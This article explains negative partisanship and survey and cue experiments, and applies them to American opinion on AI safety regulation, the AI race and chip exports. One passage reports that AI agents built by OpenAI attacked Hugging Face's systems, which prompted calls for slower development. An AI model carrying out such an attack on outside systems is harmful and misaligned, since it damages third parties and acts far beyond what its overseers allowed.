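# Negative partisanship and American support for the AI race and AI safety regulation

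## Negative partisanship and the sides taken on AI policy

Negative partisanship means making political choices more out of dislike for the other party than attachment to one's own. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain voting. It may also help explain what Americans think about artificial intelligence, because President Donald Trump has made rapid AI development with few rules a prominent part of his second term, and many Democrats dislike him intensely. Much of the public argument is about whether companies must test their models before release, whether the United States must stay ahead of China, and whether American firms may sell China their best chips. People can judge these policies on their merits, or by who supports them or gains from them, including the president, the heads of the AI companies and the Chinese government.

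### Voting against the other party

In *The rise of negative partisanship and the nationalization of U.S. elections* (2016), the political scientists Abramowitz and Webster tried to explain why Americans were voting so loyally for one party when fewer of them identified with one. They used the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that has asked people about their party since 1952. In 2012, 91 percent of respondents who identified with a party or leaned towards one voted for its presidential candidate, which tied the record. Yet only 63 percent of voters named a party when interviewers first asked, the lowest share in the survey's history.

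Abramowitz and Webster found their answer in how voters felt about the opposing party. The survey's feeling thermometer asks people to rate a party or person from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Between 1980 and 2012, voters' average rating of their own party fell only from 72 to 70, while their average rating of the other party fell from 45 to 30. The share of voters who rated the other party at 30 or lower rose from 27 to 56 percent.

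Hostility to the other party also predicted how people voted. Abramowitz and Webster counted voters as consistently loyal if they chose their own party's candidates for president, House and Senate in the same election. In 2008 and 2012, voters' rating of the other party was by far the strongest predictor of such loyalty, well ahead of their rating of their own. Where no House or Senate incumbent was running, they estimated that a voter who rated the other party 0 had a 94 percent chance of being consistently loyal, compared with 65 percent for a voter who gave it a neutral 50.

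Someone who has already chosen a candidate may then come to dislike the alternative, in which case the choice explains the hostility. Abramowitz and Webster checked this with the 2012 survey, which questioned the same people before and after the election. After they allowed for how people said they would vote, dislike of the other party before the election still helped to predict the presidential vote, but warmth towards one's own party did not. This evidence is weak because it depends on the fewer than 2 percent of voters who did not vote as they had said they would.

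If voters mainly want to keep the other party out of power, it should matter less which office is at stake, and election returns show this. In contested House districts, the correlation between Democrats' House and presidential results averaged 0.54 from 1972 to 1980 and 0.94 in 2012 and 2014. Abramowitz and Webster concluded that members of Congress have little reason to court the other party's supporters and that major bipartisan laws become unlikely.

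It is less clear how much of the hostility is directed at parties and how much at particular politicians. Abramowitz and Webster leaned towards parties, predicting in a 2015 essay for the Center for Politics that the choice of nominees would not change the basic shape of the 2016 race. *Bad characters or just more polarization?*, by Christenson and Weisberg, examined ratings of candidates in the same survey series from 1984 to 2016. It found unusually many ratings of zero in 2004, in 2012 and especially in 2016, the year Trump first ran, and most of them went to the other party's candidate. A party's opponents can therefore come to loathe its leader in particular, which matters for AI policy because it is now closely tied to one president.

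### Dislike, attachment and cues

Positive partisanship is political choice based on attachment to one's own party. It can produce the same vote and opinion as negative partisanship. Affective polarization measures the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. On the averages above, the gap widened from 27 points in 1980 to 40 in 2012. Whether attachment or hostility produces the gap cannot be determined from the gap alone. A Democrat who rates her own party 90 and the Republicans 50 has the same 40-point gap as one who rates them 60 and 20, but hostility accounts for most of the gap only in the second case.

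How much people like their own party is also almost unrelated to how much they dislike the other. Across elections from 1978 to 2012, Abramowitz and Webster found an average correlation of only −0.09 between voters' ratings of the two parties. It shrank to −0.01 once they controlled for how strongly people identified with a party.

All of this concerns votes, and applying it to policy takes an extra step. In an American general election, a voter who cannot stand one party has, in practice, only one alternative. Someone who dislikes Trump's approach to AI has several. They could favour a ban on the most advanced systems, mandatory testing, a licensing scheme or a study commission, and their dislike of Trump does not determine which. Also, not everyone knows where Trump stands on AI.

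Dislike of a party or leader can shape a person's opinion on a policy only if the person has a party cue, meaning information about which party or leader backs or opposes the policy. An out-party cue comes from the party the person does not belong to. Backlash is moving away from a policy because a disliked actor supports it. Trump wants to leave AI companies largely alone, so backlash against him could push a Democrat towards wanting rules for them. Where he favours selling chips to China, it could also push her towards wanting to stop the sales. But she may want rules because Democratic leaders do, or because she already wanted government to regulate powerful industries long before Trump entered politics, so her support for rules alone does not show backlash.

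### What the policies are

Safety regulation means binding rules on advanced AI, such as testing before release, outside audits, licences or limits on development. It does not include voluntary frameworks, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models in August 2026 but had not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

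In preemption, a federal law or order overrides state AI laws. States have acted while Congress has not, so a federal measure that blocks state rules without replacing them would leave less regulation than before.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, mainly to China. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run leading models, so restricting chip sales is a natural way to control AI development.

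Race framing presents AI development as a contest that the United States must win, usually against China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing this race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. By 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was warning senators that restrictions on American technology would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, claiming that the bill would help China take the lead. Transformer criticises the race story and has a stake in the argument, because its main funder also supported research centres that shaped the case for chip controls. Its examples still show that businesses were using the Chinese threat to oppose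 safety rules years before Trump's second term.

### Who has stood where since 2022

A Democratic administration made the first major federal move in the contest over AI chips. On 7 October 2022, President Joe Biden's Commerce Department issued two rules that restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Transformer describes officials who became convinced that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, would gain a lasting advantage. Biden also signed an executive order on AI oversight, so his administration both framed AI as a race and regulated it to some extent at home.

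Trump revoked Biden's AI oversight order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 23 July 2025, his administration published its own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). Ford summarizes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). In the plan's opening statement, Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and discourage states from regulating AI.

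Biden's officials had used the AI race to justify withholding chips from China. The Trump administration also invoked the race, but used it to justify loosening the limits on chip sales to China during 2025. David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own.

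Preemption split Republicans. In 2025 the party's leaders in Congress tried twice to attach it to must-pass bills and failed both times, according to Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption. Trump then signed an executive order directing Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a large bill of her own. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, more of them were doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

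Trump has also intervened in AI more than his slogans suggest. In June 2026 he issued an order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). His administration has also moved against individual firms, and the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, wrote in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that in June AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

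The sharpest public break came in September 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump rejected the call the next day in Ireland. He conceded that some regulation might be needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 14 September he went further and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Such a statement could easily lead people to judge AI rules by their opinion of Trump.

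Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) argued that by late September, Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. On 29 September, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have board committees review the results. The accord also allowed that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

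### Splits inside both parties

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) shows that in mid-September, views on AI safety regulation crossed party lines more than Trump's speeches might suggest. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and then the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating AI's "existential risk". John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrow plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson stayed closer to Trump. He rejected an emergency moratorium and said he worried about losing the lead over China, though he too accepted the need for "some guardrails".

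Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for decisive action to slow the pace but named no concrete steps. Democrats were already divided before the September alarm. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one wing seeking compromise with Republicans and another seeking sweeping rules, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft.

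Business is also divided. In September the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for restraint, while venture capitalists close to Trump dismissed the warnings as a ploy by dominant firms to secure rules that suit them. Distrust of large technology companies could make a progressive who hears that argument more suspicious of regulation, but it could also lead a conservative to side with Hawley.

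With the sides this mixed, it is hard to infer people's motives from their positions. A Democrat who wants the government to require safety tests for AI models, which Trump has declined to do, may have worried about AI for years, may be following Jeffries, or may want the tests because Trump does not. A pollster would record the same answer in each case. If Trump came to back mandatory testing, as the September accord allows, the Democrat who worries about AI would presumably still want the tests, but the one who was reacting to Trump might not. It is just as hard to tell whether a Republican opposes testing because Democrats ask for it.

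## How researchers separate dislike of an actor from a view on the issue

Suppose a poll finds that 75 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans want the government to test AI models before release (the figures are invented). Three explanations could fit this partisan gap of 20 percentage points. Democrats may trust regulators more, in which case the gap existed before any politician took a side. Support may have started at 55 percent in both parties, then risen to 75 among Democrats out of loyalty when their leaders endorsed testing. Or support may have started at 75 percent in both parties, then fallen to 55 among Republicans because they dislike the Democrats who endorsed testing. Only the third explanation is negative partisanship, and this poll alone can't show which one is correct.

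Equal support in both parties doesn't rule out negative partisanship either. If dislike of Democrats lowered Republican support for a policy from 90 percent to 75, and Democratic support was also 75 percent, a poll would show no gap between the parties. Researchers therefore need to measure how much people dislike the other side and how their answers change when they learn who supports the policy.

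### Measuring dislike

Researchers usually measure dislike with the feeling thermometer. *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), from the political science website Good Authority, shows that ratings of the other party have kept falling since 2012, when Abramowitz and Webster's figures end. In live interviews, people who identified with a party or leaned towards one rated the other party 31 on average in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Ratings were 6 to 8 points lower when people filled in the survey themselves, probably because they soften harsh views in front of an interviewer. Good Authority warns against reading a low rating as hatred, since the question measures only warmth and favourability.

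Other surveys ask how well words such as "honest" or "selfish" describe the other party, or how often people trust it to do what is right. Social-distance questions ask how comfortable people would be with a friend, neighbour or son- or daughter-in-law from the other party. Druckman and Levendusky (2018), in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship?*, asked 2,224 Americans all of these questions in late 2017. Among partisans, the thermometer, trait and trust ratings of the other party correlated fairly closely with one another (0.52 to 0.63), but only weakly with social distance (0.25 or less). About 80 percent of the sample were comfortable having friends or neighbours from the other party, and only 5 percent said a marriage across party lines would leave them extremely upset. A person can distrust Republicans in office and still get on well with Republican neighbours,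 so the thermometer and trust questions are probably more useful for studying opinions about AI policy.

Party ratings also depend on whom people have in mind. Druckman and Levendusky randomly assigned respondents to rate the other party's voters, its candidates and elected officials, or simply the party. The average ratings were 28.8 for the voters, 24.7 for the politicians and 23.4 for the party. The ratings of the politicians and the party were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that people who rate "the Republican Party" are thinking mostly of its politicians. A researcher studying dislike of Trump or Sam Altman should still ask respondents to rate that person by name.

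The strength of someone's party identification is a weak guide to how much they dislike the other party. Bankert and Zingher (2026) tested this in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* with an August 2024 survey of 1,003 Americans, leaving out pure independents. Strength of identification had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.15 with three measures of hostility to the other party, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in each. Its correlation with thermometer ratings in the American National Election Studies was higher but still modest, reaching 0.31 in 2024. People who only lean towards a party rated the other party's supporters more coldly than weak partisans did, at about 24 degrees compared with 32, while strong partisans gave them about 20. Bankert and Zingher suggest that leaners may use dislike of one party as a partial substitute for attachment to the other, though they lacked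 the data to test this.

### The three-group experiment

A thermometer can show that a Democrat dislikes Trump, but not whether this affects her opinion of an AI bill. For that, researchers vary the party cue and hold the policy fixed. The standard experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher records each person's party and thermometer ratings before mentioning any policy.
2. A computer assigns people at random to one of three groups, so that on average the groups have the same values, knowledge and existing opinions.
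3. Everyone reads the same description of the policy. The no-cue group reads nothing about its supporters, the own-party group reads that their own party backs it, and the out-party group reads that the other party backs it.
4. Everyone says whether they support the policy.

The same sentence works differently on different people. "Republican leaders support this bill" is an own-party cue for a Republican and an out-party cue for a Democrat, so the researcher has to sort respondents by party before comparing their answers. Two subtractions then give the results:

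- Own-party effect = support with the own-party cue − support with no cue
- Out-party effect = support with the out-party cue − support with no cue

Here is an invented example for Democrats who read about a bill that would require safety tests for AI models.

| Group | Support for the bill | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | – |
| Democrats back it | 66% | 66 − 60 = +6 points |
| Republicans back it | 45% | 45 − 60 = −15 points |

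Most of these Democrats like the bill on its merits. Their own party's endorsement raises their support a little, while the Republican endorsement lowers it by considerably more, and a drop like this is how backlash shows up in an experiment.

Without the no-cue group, the researcher would know only that support was 21 points higher when Democrats backed the bill than when Republicans did. If 45 percent would have supported the bill anyway, all 21 points would be loyalty to the Democrats. If 66 percent would have supported it anyway, all 21 would be backlash against the Republican endorsement. Because support in the no-cue group was 60 percent, the researcher can attribute 6 points to loyalty and 15 to backlash. Polls that ask people to choose between "the Democratic plan" and "the Republican plan" have no such baseline, so researchers cannot use them to separate the two effects.

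Sample size matters more here than in an ordinary poll. With 400 Democrats in each group, each effect would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 15-point fall would be clear but the 6-point rise could be due to chance. Showing that backlash is stronger than loyalty is harder still, because that comparison combines all three percentages and counts the no-cue figure twice. Its margin of error would be about 12 points, which is larger than the 9-point difference between the two effects. To reduce that margin to 9 points, the researcher would need nearly 700 Democrats in each group, and as many Republicans to make the same comparison among them.

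Cue experiments can also miss backlash on prominent issues, because participants may already know where politicians stand. If Democrats in the no-cue group have already read that Trump rejects AI guardrails, their answers will barely differ from those of Democrats who are told so in the experiment, even if dislike of Trump shaped both groups' opinions months ago. A small out-party effect is therefore weaker evidence against backlash when the dispute is well known than when it concerns an obscure bill.

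### How common negative partisanship is

Researchers disagree about how many people negative partisanship describes, partly because they use the term in two ways, which Lelkes (2021) distinguishes in the paper *What Do We Mean by Negative Partisanship?* Some mean that dislike of the other party predicts behaviour better than warmth towards one's own, which is close to how Abramowitz and Webster used the term. Others mean an identity based on not belonging to the other party, as when someone is a Democrat mainly in the sense of not being a Republican. Lelkes found that the two were distinct, and that disdain for the other party was no more widespread than warmth towards one's own.

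In *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, Lee, Lelkes, Hawkins and Theodoridis (2022) made the fullest case that researchers and journalists exaggerate negative partisanship. According to Good Authority, they asked partisans in a 2016 survey whether their partisanship rested on identifying with their own party or on not identifying with the other, and the positive answer was more common. They also used statements to measure attachment, such as saying "we" when talking about one's party, and hostility, such as "When people criticize this party, it makes me feel good." On these, 51 percent of respondents scored higher on the positive side, 35 percent scored higher on the negative side and 15 percent scored equally on both.

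People may not know their own motives, or may prefer to report the nicer ones, so Lee and colleagues also had participants play a token game. Players could keep their tokens, give them to a fund that helped their own team, or give them to one that also took tokens from the other team. When players learned that the other team belonged to the opposite party, they gave slightly more to the harmful fund, but they did not put hurting opponents ahead of helping their own side. Giving away a few tokens is very different from voting or supporting a national policy, though, and the game may miss hostility that people feel mainly towards politicians.

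In *A political spectrograph*, Democrats' feelings averaged about +20 towards their own party and −40 towards the Republican Party, while Republicans were evenly balanced at about +27 and −27. When the researchers repeated the survey with a different online sample, the difference between the parties vanished, and supporters of both were far more negative about the other party than positive about their own. Because the results depend so much on who takes the survey, it would be rash to call American partisanship mostly negative or mostly positive.

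The finding of Lee and colleagues is compatible with the evidence on voting, because hostility could still be the best predictor of who stays loyal on election day even if most people feel more attachment than hostility. The finding also does not settle how people form opinions on AI, since a Democrat whose partisanship is mainly affection for her party may still turn against a bill when she hears that Trump wrote it. But the 35 percent figure is a reason to doubt that everyone takes sides on AI out of spite.

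### Disliking a party or disliking its policies

The invented 15-point fall could also happen without any dislike of Republicans. A Democrat who hears that Republicans back a bill on AI testing might reasonably suspect that it is full of loopholes or that it overrides stricter state laws. She would then be reacting to what she thinks is in the bill. The same problem arose in *Affect or Ideology*, which reports a survey experiment on three hypothetical bills, including a $12 minimum wage and a larger border protection budget. The researchers acknowledged that people's feelings about a politician and their prior beliefs work together, which makes their separate effects very hard to measure.

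Political scientists have long debated a broader question, whether people dislike the other party simply because it is the other party or because they disagree with its policies. Orr and Huber (2020), in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, asked Americans how warmly they felt towards fictional people, such as a sports fan from South Carolina who is a Democrat and wants it to be easier to buy a gun. The researchers randomly varied each person's party and policy views, and whether the description mentioned each. In all three of their experiments, adding policy views cut the effect of the party label by more than half, while adding the party label cut the effect of policy views by at most 15 percent. Respondents seemed to use the label largely to guess what the person believed.

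Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, objected that views on well-known issues such as these also reveal which party someone supports. Their representative survey confirmed that people could easily tell the parties' positions apart on the issues used in earlier studies. In their experiments, policy views with a clear party brand nearly erased the effect of the party label. Views on unbranded issues, which revealed disagreement but not party loyalty, reduced it by only about a third. When the researchers randomly linked an unbranded position to a party, it began to work like a branded one. Dias and Lelkes concluded that partisan identity is the main source of the hostility, though they also found that policy views had a larger total effect on thermometer ratings than party did.

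Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) replied in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?* that the earlier results would also be expected if people cared only about policy. They showed that it is hard to change people's beliefs about someone's party without also changing their beliefs about that person's policies. When loyalty and policy agreement conflicted, partisans cared much more about agreement. Orr and colleagues accept that identity may have an effect, but claim that nobody has yet found a convincing way to isolate it.

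Some of the dispute is about which policies researchers choose to test. Anderson's student research poster, *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, addressed this by drawing 50 policies at random from a list of 261 and testing them on 2,822 people. Party never mattered more than policy, however important respondents considered the issue. A poster deserves less weight than a full paper, but its result is consistent with Orr and Huber's. On the evidence so far, policy disagreement accounts for a large part of what feeling thermometers record as dislike of a party, and the size of the remainder is unsettled.

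Researchers studying opinion on AI can reduce guesswork by telling people exactly what a bill does. If every group reads that the bill requires outside tests, sets fines and leaves state laws alone, a Democrat has much less to guess when she learns that Republicans support it. An out-party effect that remains after a detailed description is better evidence of dislike than one that appears when people read only "a bill to regulate AI". She may still suspect that a Republican administration would enforce the bill weakly, so a detailed description cannot remove every reasonable inference.

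### When the disagreement comes first

Policy disagreements can also cause the dislike. Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, tested this on 11,001 people in the United States and nine European countries in the summer of 2021. They randomly assigned people to describe the parties' disagreements over economic issues such as taxes, the parties' disagreements over cultural issues such as immigration, or, as a control, their own holiday plans. Everyone then said how often they could trust supporters of opposing parties to do what is right for the country.

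People who had just written about political disputes were less trusting, by about the same amount for economic and cultural issues. The drop was 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, which Gidron and colleagues equate to 0.12 points on a 10-point thermometer. They stress that the experiment shows whether disputes cause distrust, not how much. A few minutes of writing cannot reproduce years of political argument, but it also focuses people on disputes they might otherwise ignore. Distrust was especially high among right-wing respondents in the cultural group who brought up immigration. That result is less secure than the main one because respondents chose whether to bring it up, although the researchers compared them with similar people in the control group.

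Someone who has worried about AI for years may likewise come to dislike Trump because he dismisses the danger. A poll would then find the strongest support for safety rules among the people who rate him lowest, just as it would if dislike of him had caused that support. Asking for the thermometer rating before the AI questions keeps those questions from increasing the dislike, but it doesn't show whether the dislike or the view on AI came first. Interviewing the same people before and after an AI dispute becomes prominent would be more informative.

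Random assignment only partly solves this problem. Researchers can randomly choose who reads that Trump supports a bill, which shows whether the cue changes people's answers, but they cannot randomly assign people to dislike him. If his harshest critics react most strongly to the cue, the reason may be their dislike or something that tends to accompany it, such as ideology. Bankert and Zingher found that among strong partisans, those at the ideological extremes rated the other party's supporters about 12 degrees lower than moderates did, after controlling for religion, education and other characteristics. Trump's harshest critics are therefore likely to include many of the most committed liberals, who may react strongly to his endorsement because they expect his bills to be bad.

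## What experiments on party endorsements have found

Researchers have tested how party endorsements affect opinion on immigration, trade, taxes, the minimum wage and many other policies. In some experiments, the other party's endorsement reduces support for a policy more than an endorsement from people's own party increases it. In others, the endorsement from their own party has the larger effect, or neither has much effect. Comparing the experiments helps show when dislike of a politician is likely to affect opinion on an unfamiliar subject like AI policy.

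### When the other side's candidate agrees with you

Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, used policies on immigration reform and housing foreclosures because Barack Obama and John McCain held the same positions on them in the 2008 presidential campaign. Either name could therefore be attached to the same policy without misleading anyone. Some participants read only the policy, while others also read that Obama supported it or that McCain did.

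Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy when they read that McCain backed it, and Republicans were more likely to oppose one that Obama backed. An endorsement from their own party's candidate did not make either group more supportive. In *Polarizing Cues* (2014), a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, which published the experiment, Nicholson warned that presidents are likely to meet opposition simply because of their party.

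This is the clearest case of backlash among these experiments, but the experiment may have found no own-party effect simply because many people already knew where their own candidate stood. The campaign may also have made people unusually hostile to the other candidate.

*Affect or Ideology* (2023) looked more closely at who reacts badly to the other party. The researchers surveyed Americans in September and October 2022 and kept 3,098 after removing people who repeatedly gave the same answer. Participants read about the minimum wage bill, the border protection bill and a third bill that would raise farm subsidies. For each bill, the researchers randomly assigned a sponsor that was Democratic, Republican or a group with no party ties. Some Democrats therefore read about Republicans who wanted a higher minimum wage, which let the researchers see how people respond when they dislike the sponsor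 but probably like the bill.

Support rose when people's own party sponsored a bill and fell when the other party did, and the drop was usually larger than the rise. The researchers then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding which characteristics separate people who react strongly from people who barely react. Own-party sponsorship had much the same effect on everyone, with one exception among Republicans on the border bill. Reactions to the other party's sponsorship varied far more. People with the most polarized feelings about the parties reacted most negatively, while those with the least polarized feelings hardly reacted. How liberal or conservative people were made no clear difference.

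The evidence was more consistent for Democrats, whose reactions to Republican sponsors varied in this way on all three bills. Among Republicans, such variation was detectable only on the border bill.

These reactions cannot be attributed to dislike alone, because the thermometer measure combined feelings about both parties and so also reflected attachment. The other measure that mattered was social distance, such as a person's willingness to live next door to Republicans. It predicted reactions better than trust in the parties did, which is surprising because it seems to have little to do with a farm bill. The researchers chose fairly mild proposals, and they expect ideology to matter more on issues where people have firmer views.

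### Republicans who followed Trump to the left

Party loyalty and ideology are hard to tell apart because most Republicans are conservative and so are most Republican proposals. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could separate them after Trump's election because he had made both liberal and conservative policy statements. Their experiment used his real positions. A Republican guided by conservative principles should have accepted the conservative ones and resisted the liberal ones.

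Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Those most likely to do so knew little about politics, identified strongly as Republicans, approved of him or called themselves conservative. Self-described conservatives moved left when Trump did, which makes it hard to take ideological labels at face value. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle.

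Nicholson had found no such attraction to McCain or Obama. One possible reason is that Trump has a more devoted personal following than McCain had. Another is that a liberal statement from a Republican president is news to most people, while a candidate's well-known campaign position is not. Either way, Barber and Pope found strong positive partisanship.

### A trade deal most people could not judge

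Barber and Pope's result about knowledge leaves open what happens when nearly everyone knows little, and trade agreements are a good test of this. The 2020 agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada is 930 pages long without its tariff schedules, so even an interested voter has to rely on someone else's account of it.

In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) described a fictional free trade agreement with the United Kingdom to 964 volunteers from a Harvard survey panel in March 2023. One-seventh read only the description. The others also read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans in Congress, or most members of both parties either supported or opposed the agreement. The table gives the change in support compared with people who read only the description.

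| What people read | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Their own party supports the agreement | −1 point (not significant) |
| Their own party opposes it | −19 points |
| The other party supports it | −13 points |
| The other party opposes it | −2 points (not significant) |
| Both parties support it | +6 points (not significant) |
| Both parties oppose it | −15 points |

Ma and Miles also give slightly different estimates, in which opposition from people's own party lowered support by 22 points and endorsement by the other party lowered it by 10. In both sets of estimates, these cues lowered support, but endorsement by people's own party or opposition from the other did not reliably raise it.

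Support for the agreement fell both when the other party endorsed it and when people's own party opposed it, but only the first drop is backlash. The second was at least as large, though the groups were too small to establish which effect is really larger. Testing only endorsements would have left out the second drop and made dislike of the other party look like the main reason support fell.

Ma and Miles could not rule out that encouraging news failed to raise support for the agreement because about 80 percent of all participants supported it, which left limited room for an increase. However, fewer people believed that the agreement would benefit them, their community or the country, and encouraging news did not raise those beliefs either.

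Ma and Miles suggest instead that people fear being among the losers from trade. Trade usually spreads its gains thinly across a country and concentrates its losses on particular workers and towns, so people learn more about their own prospects from a warning than from reassurance. To test this, Ma and Miles ran a second experiment in July 2023 with 974 people from the same panel. It covered a trade deal with Japan, a 2 percent income tax cut for households earning under $100,000, and a bill letting employers hire 14- and 15-year-olds without a permit. Negative cues again lowered support for the trade deal, but no cue had a detectable effect on support for the other two bills. People could work out whether they would get the tax cut, and many probably already had moral views about young teenagers working.

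The second experiment is weaker evidence about negative partisanship than the first. Everyone who read one party's position on the trade deal also read the other's, so Democrats who learned that Republicans supported it also learned whether their own party supported or opposed it. Both experiments also relied on volunteers. In the first, about two-thirds of the volunteers were men and about two-thirds had a college education.

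Warnings made people more likely to look for information. After the first survey, Ma and Miles offered participants articles and statements about a real trade agreement, and half of the participants opened at least one. People who had read that their own party opposed the deal were 11 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had read nothing about either party's position, and those who had read that the other party supported it were 9 points more likely. They may have been worried about losing out, or surprised by the parties' positions.

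Party labels may also work differently in other countries. Ma and Miles describe an experiment by Dür and Schlipphak in Spain and Germany on a proposed EU-US trade agreement. When a party that people distrusted took a position on the agreement, their support for it fell, whether the party backed or opposed it. If people simply did the opposite of what a distrusted party wanted, the party's opposition should have raised support.

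### Learning who the newcomers vote for

A policy can become associated with a party without anyone endorsing it. In the week before the 2024 presidential election, researchers asked 3,000 Americans whether the United States should permit more immigration from Venezuela or Vietnam. About half of them first read that most immigrants from that country supported Trump and the Republican Party. The researchers chose these countries because immigrants from both had swung heavily towards Trump in 2020.

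Among people who did not read the information about Trump, 80 percent assumed that the immigrants would vote for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Democrats in this group rated their support for more immigration at 5.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and Republicans rated theirs at 3.0. Reading the information lowered Democrats' support by 0.9 points and raised Republicans' by 1.3, which eliminated the difference between the parties. Independents' support barely changed. Support fell by 1.1 points among strong Democrats and 0.6 among weaker ones, and rose by 1.7 among strong Republicans and about 1 among weaker ones.

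One sentence could close the gap between the parties on immigration, an issue that has divided them for years. This implies that firm opinions on a familiar issue can depend on beliefs about which party will benefit. But Democrats who want fewer future Trump voters may only want their party to win elections, and the researchers could not separate this motive from a preference for like-minded people. The attraction among Republicans was also at least as large as the repulsion among Democrats, so the result does not show that dislike is the stronger force.

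### Putting a price on Trump's endorsement

Politico and the polling firm Public First tried to put a monetary value on an endorsement. They surveyed 2,051 American adults online from 18 to 21 October 2025, according to Newsmax (2025). Participants saw pairs of hypothetical bills described only by their measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and by whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed them. Public First's Seb Wride said that once a politician has announced a policy, a poll may be unable to separate support for it from support for the politician.

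Analysts can calculate the dollar value of an endorsement in such a test without asking participants for a figure, by comparing how much taxes and endorsements affect their choices. Suppose that each extra $10 a month in tax made Trump voters 2 percentage points less likely to choose a bill, while Trump's endorsement made them 13 points more likely to choose it (both figures are invented). The endorsement would then offset a tax increase of 13 ÷ 2 × $10 = $65 a month.

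The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed, but only $27 for one backed by Republican lawmakers and not Trump. This fits Barber and Pope's finding that many Republicans follow Trump personally. Harris voters would support a Trump-backed bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. They would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or a 40-cent cut in egg prices, to oppose him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

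Party loyalty was worth about the same on both sides. Newsmax reports that Harris voters would accept $61 a month for a bill that Democrats backed, close to the $65 for Trump's supporters. Comparing that $65 only with the $33 for Harris voters' opposition to Trump could make his supporters look twice as partisan as his opponents. Newsmax came close to this conclusion when it wrote that Republicans would pay almost twice as much as Democratic voters would for their own candidates' policies. If Public First measured both of the Harris voters' figures against a bill with no endorsement, their attachment to Democrats was worth nearly twice as much as their opposition to Trump, roughly the reverse of what Nicholson found in 2008.

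These prices probably exaggerate what people would give up in practice, since respondents didn't actually have to pay higher taxes. Wride said the pollsters had "cut out all the substance of the announcement", which made the politicians' positions easier to isolate but left people to guess what else a Trump-backed bill contained.

### Adding arguments and real news

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested whether messages containing arguments and evidence still persuaded people who also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The experiment included 4,531 Americans and used 48 messages on 24 policy issues.

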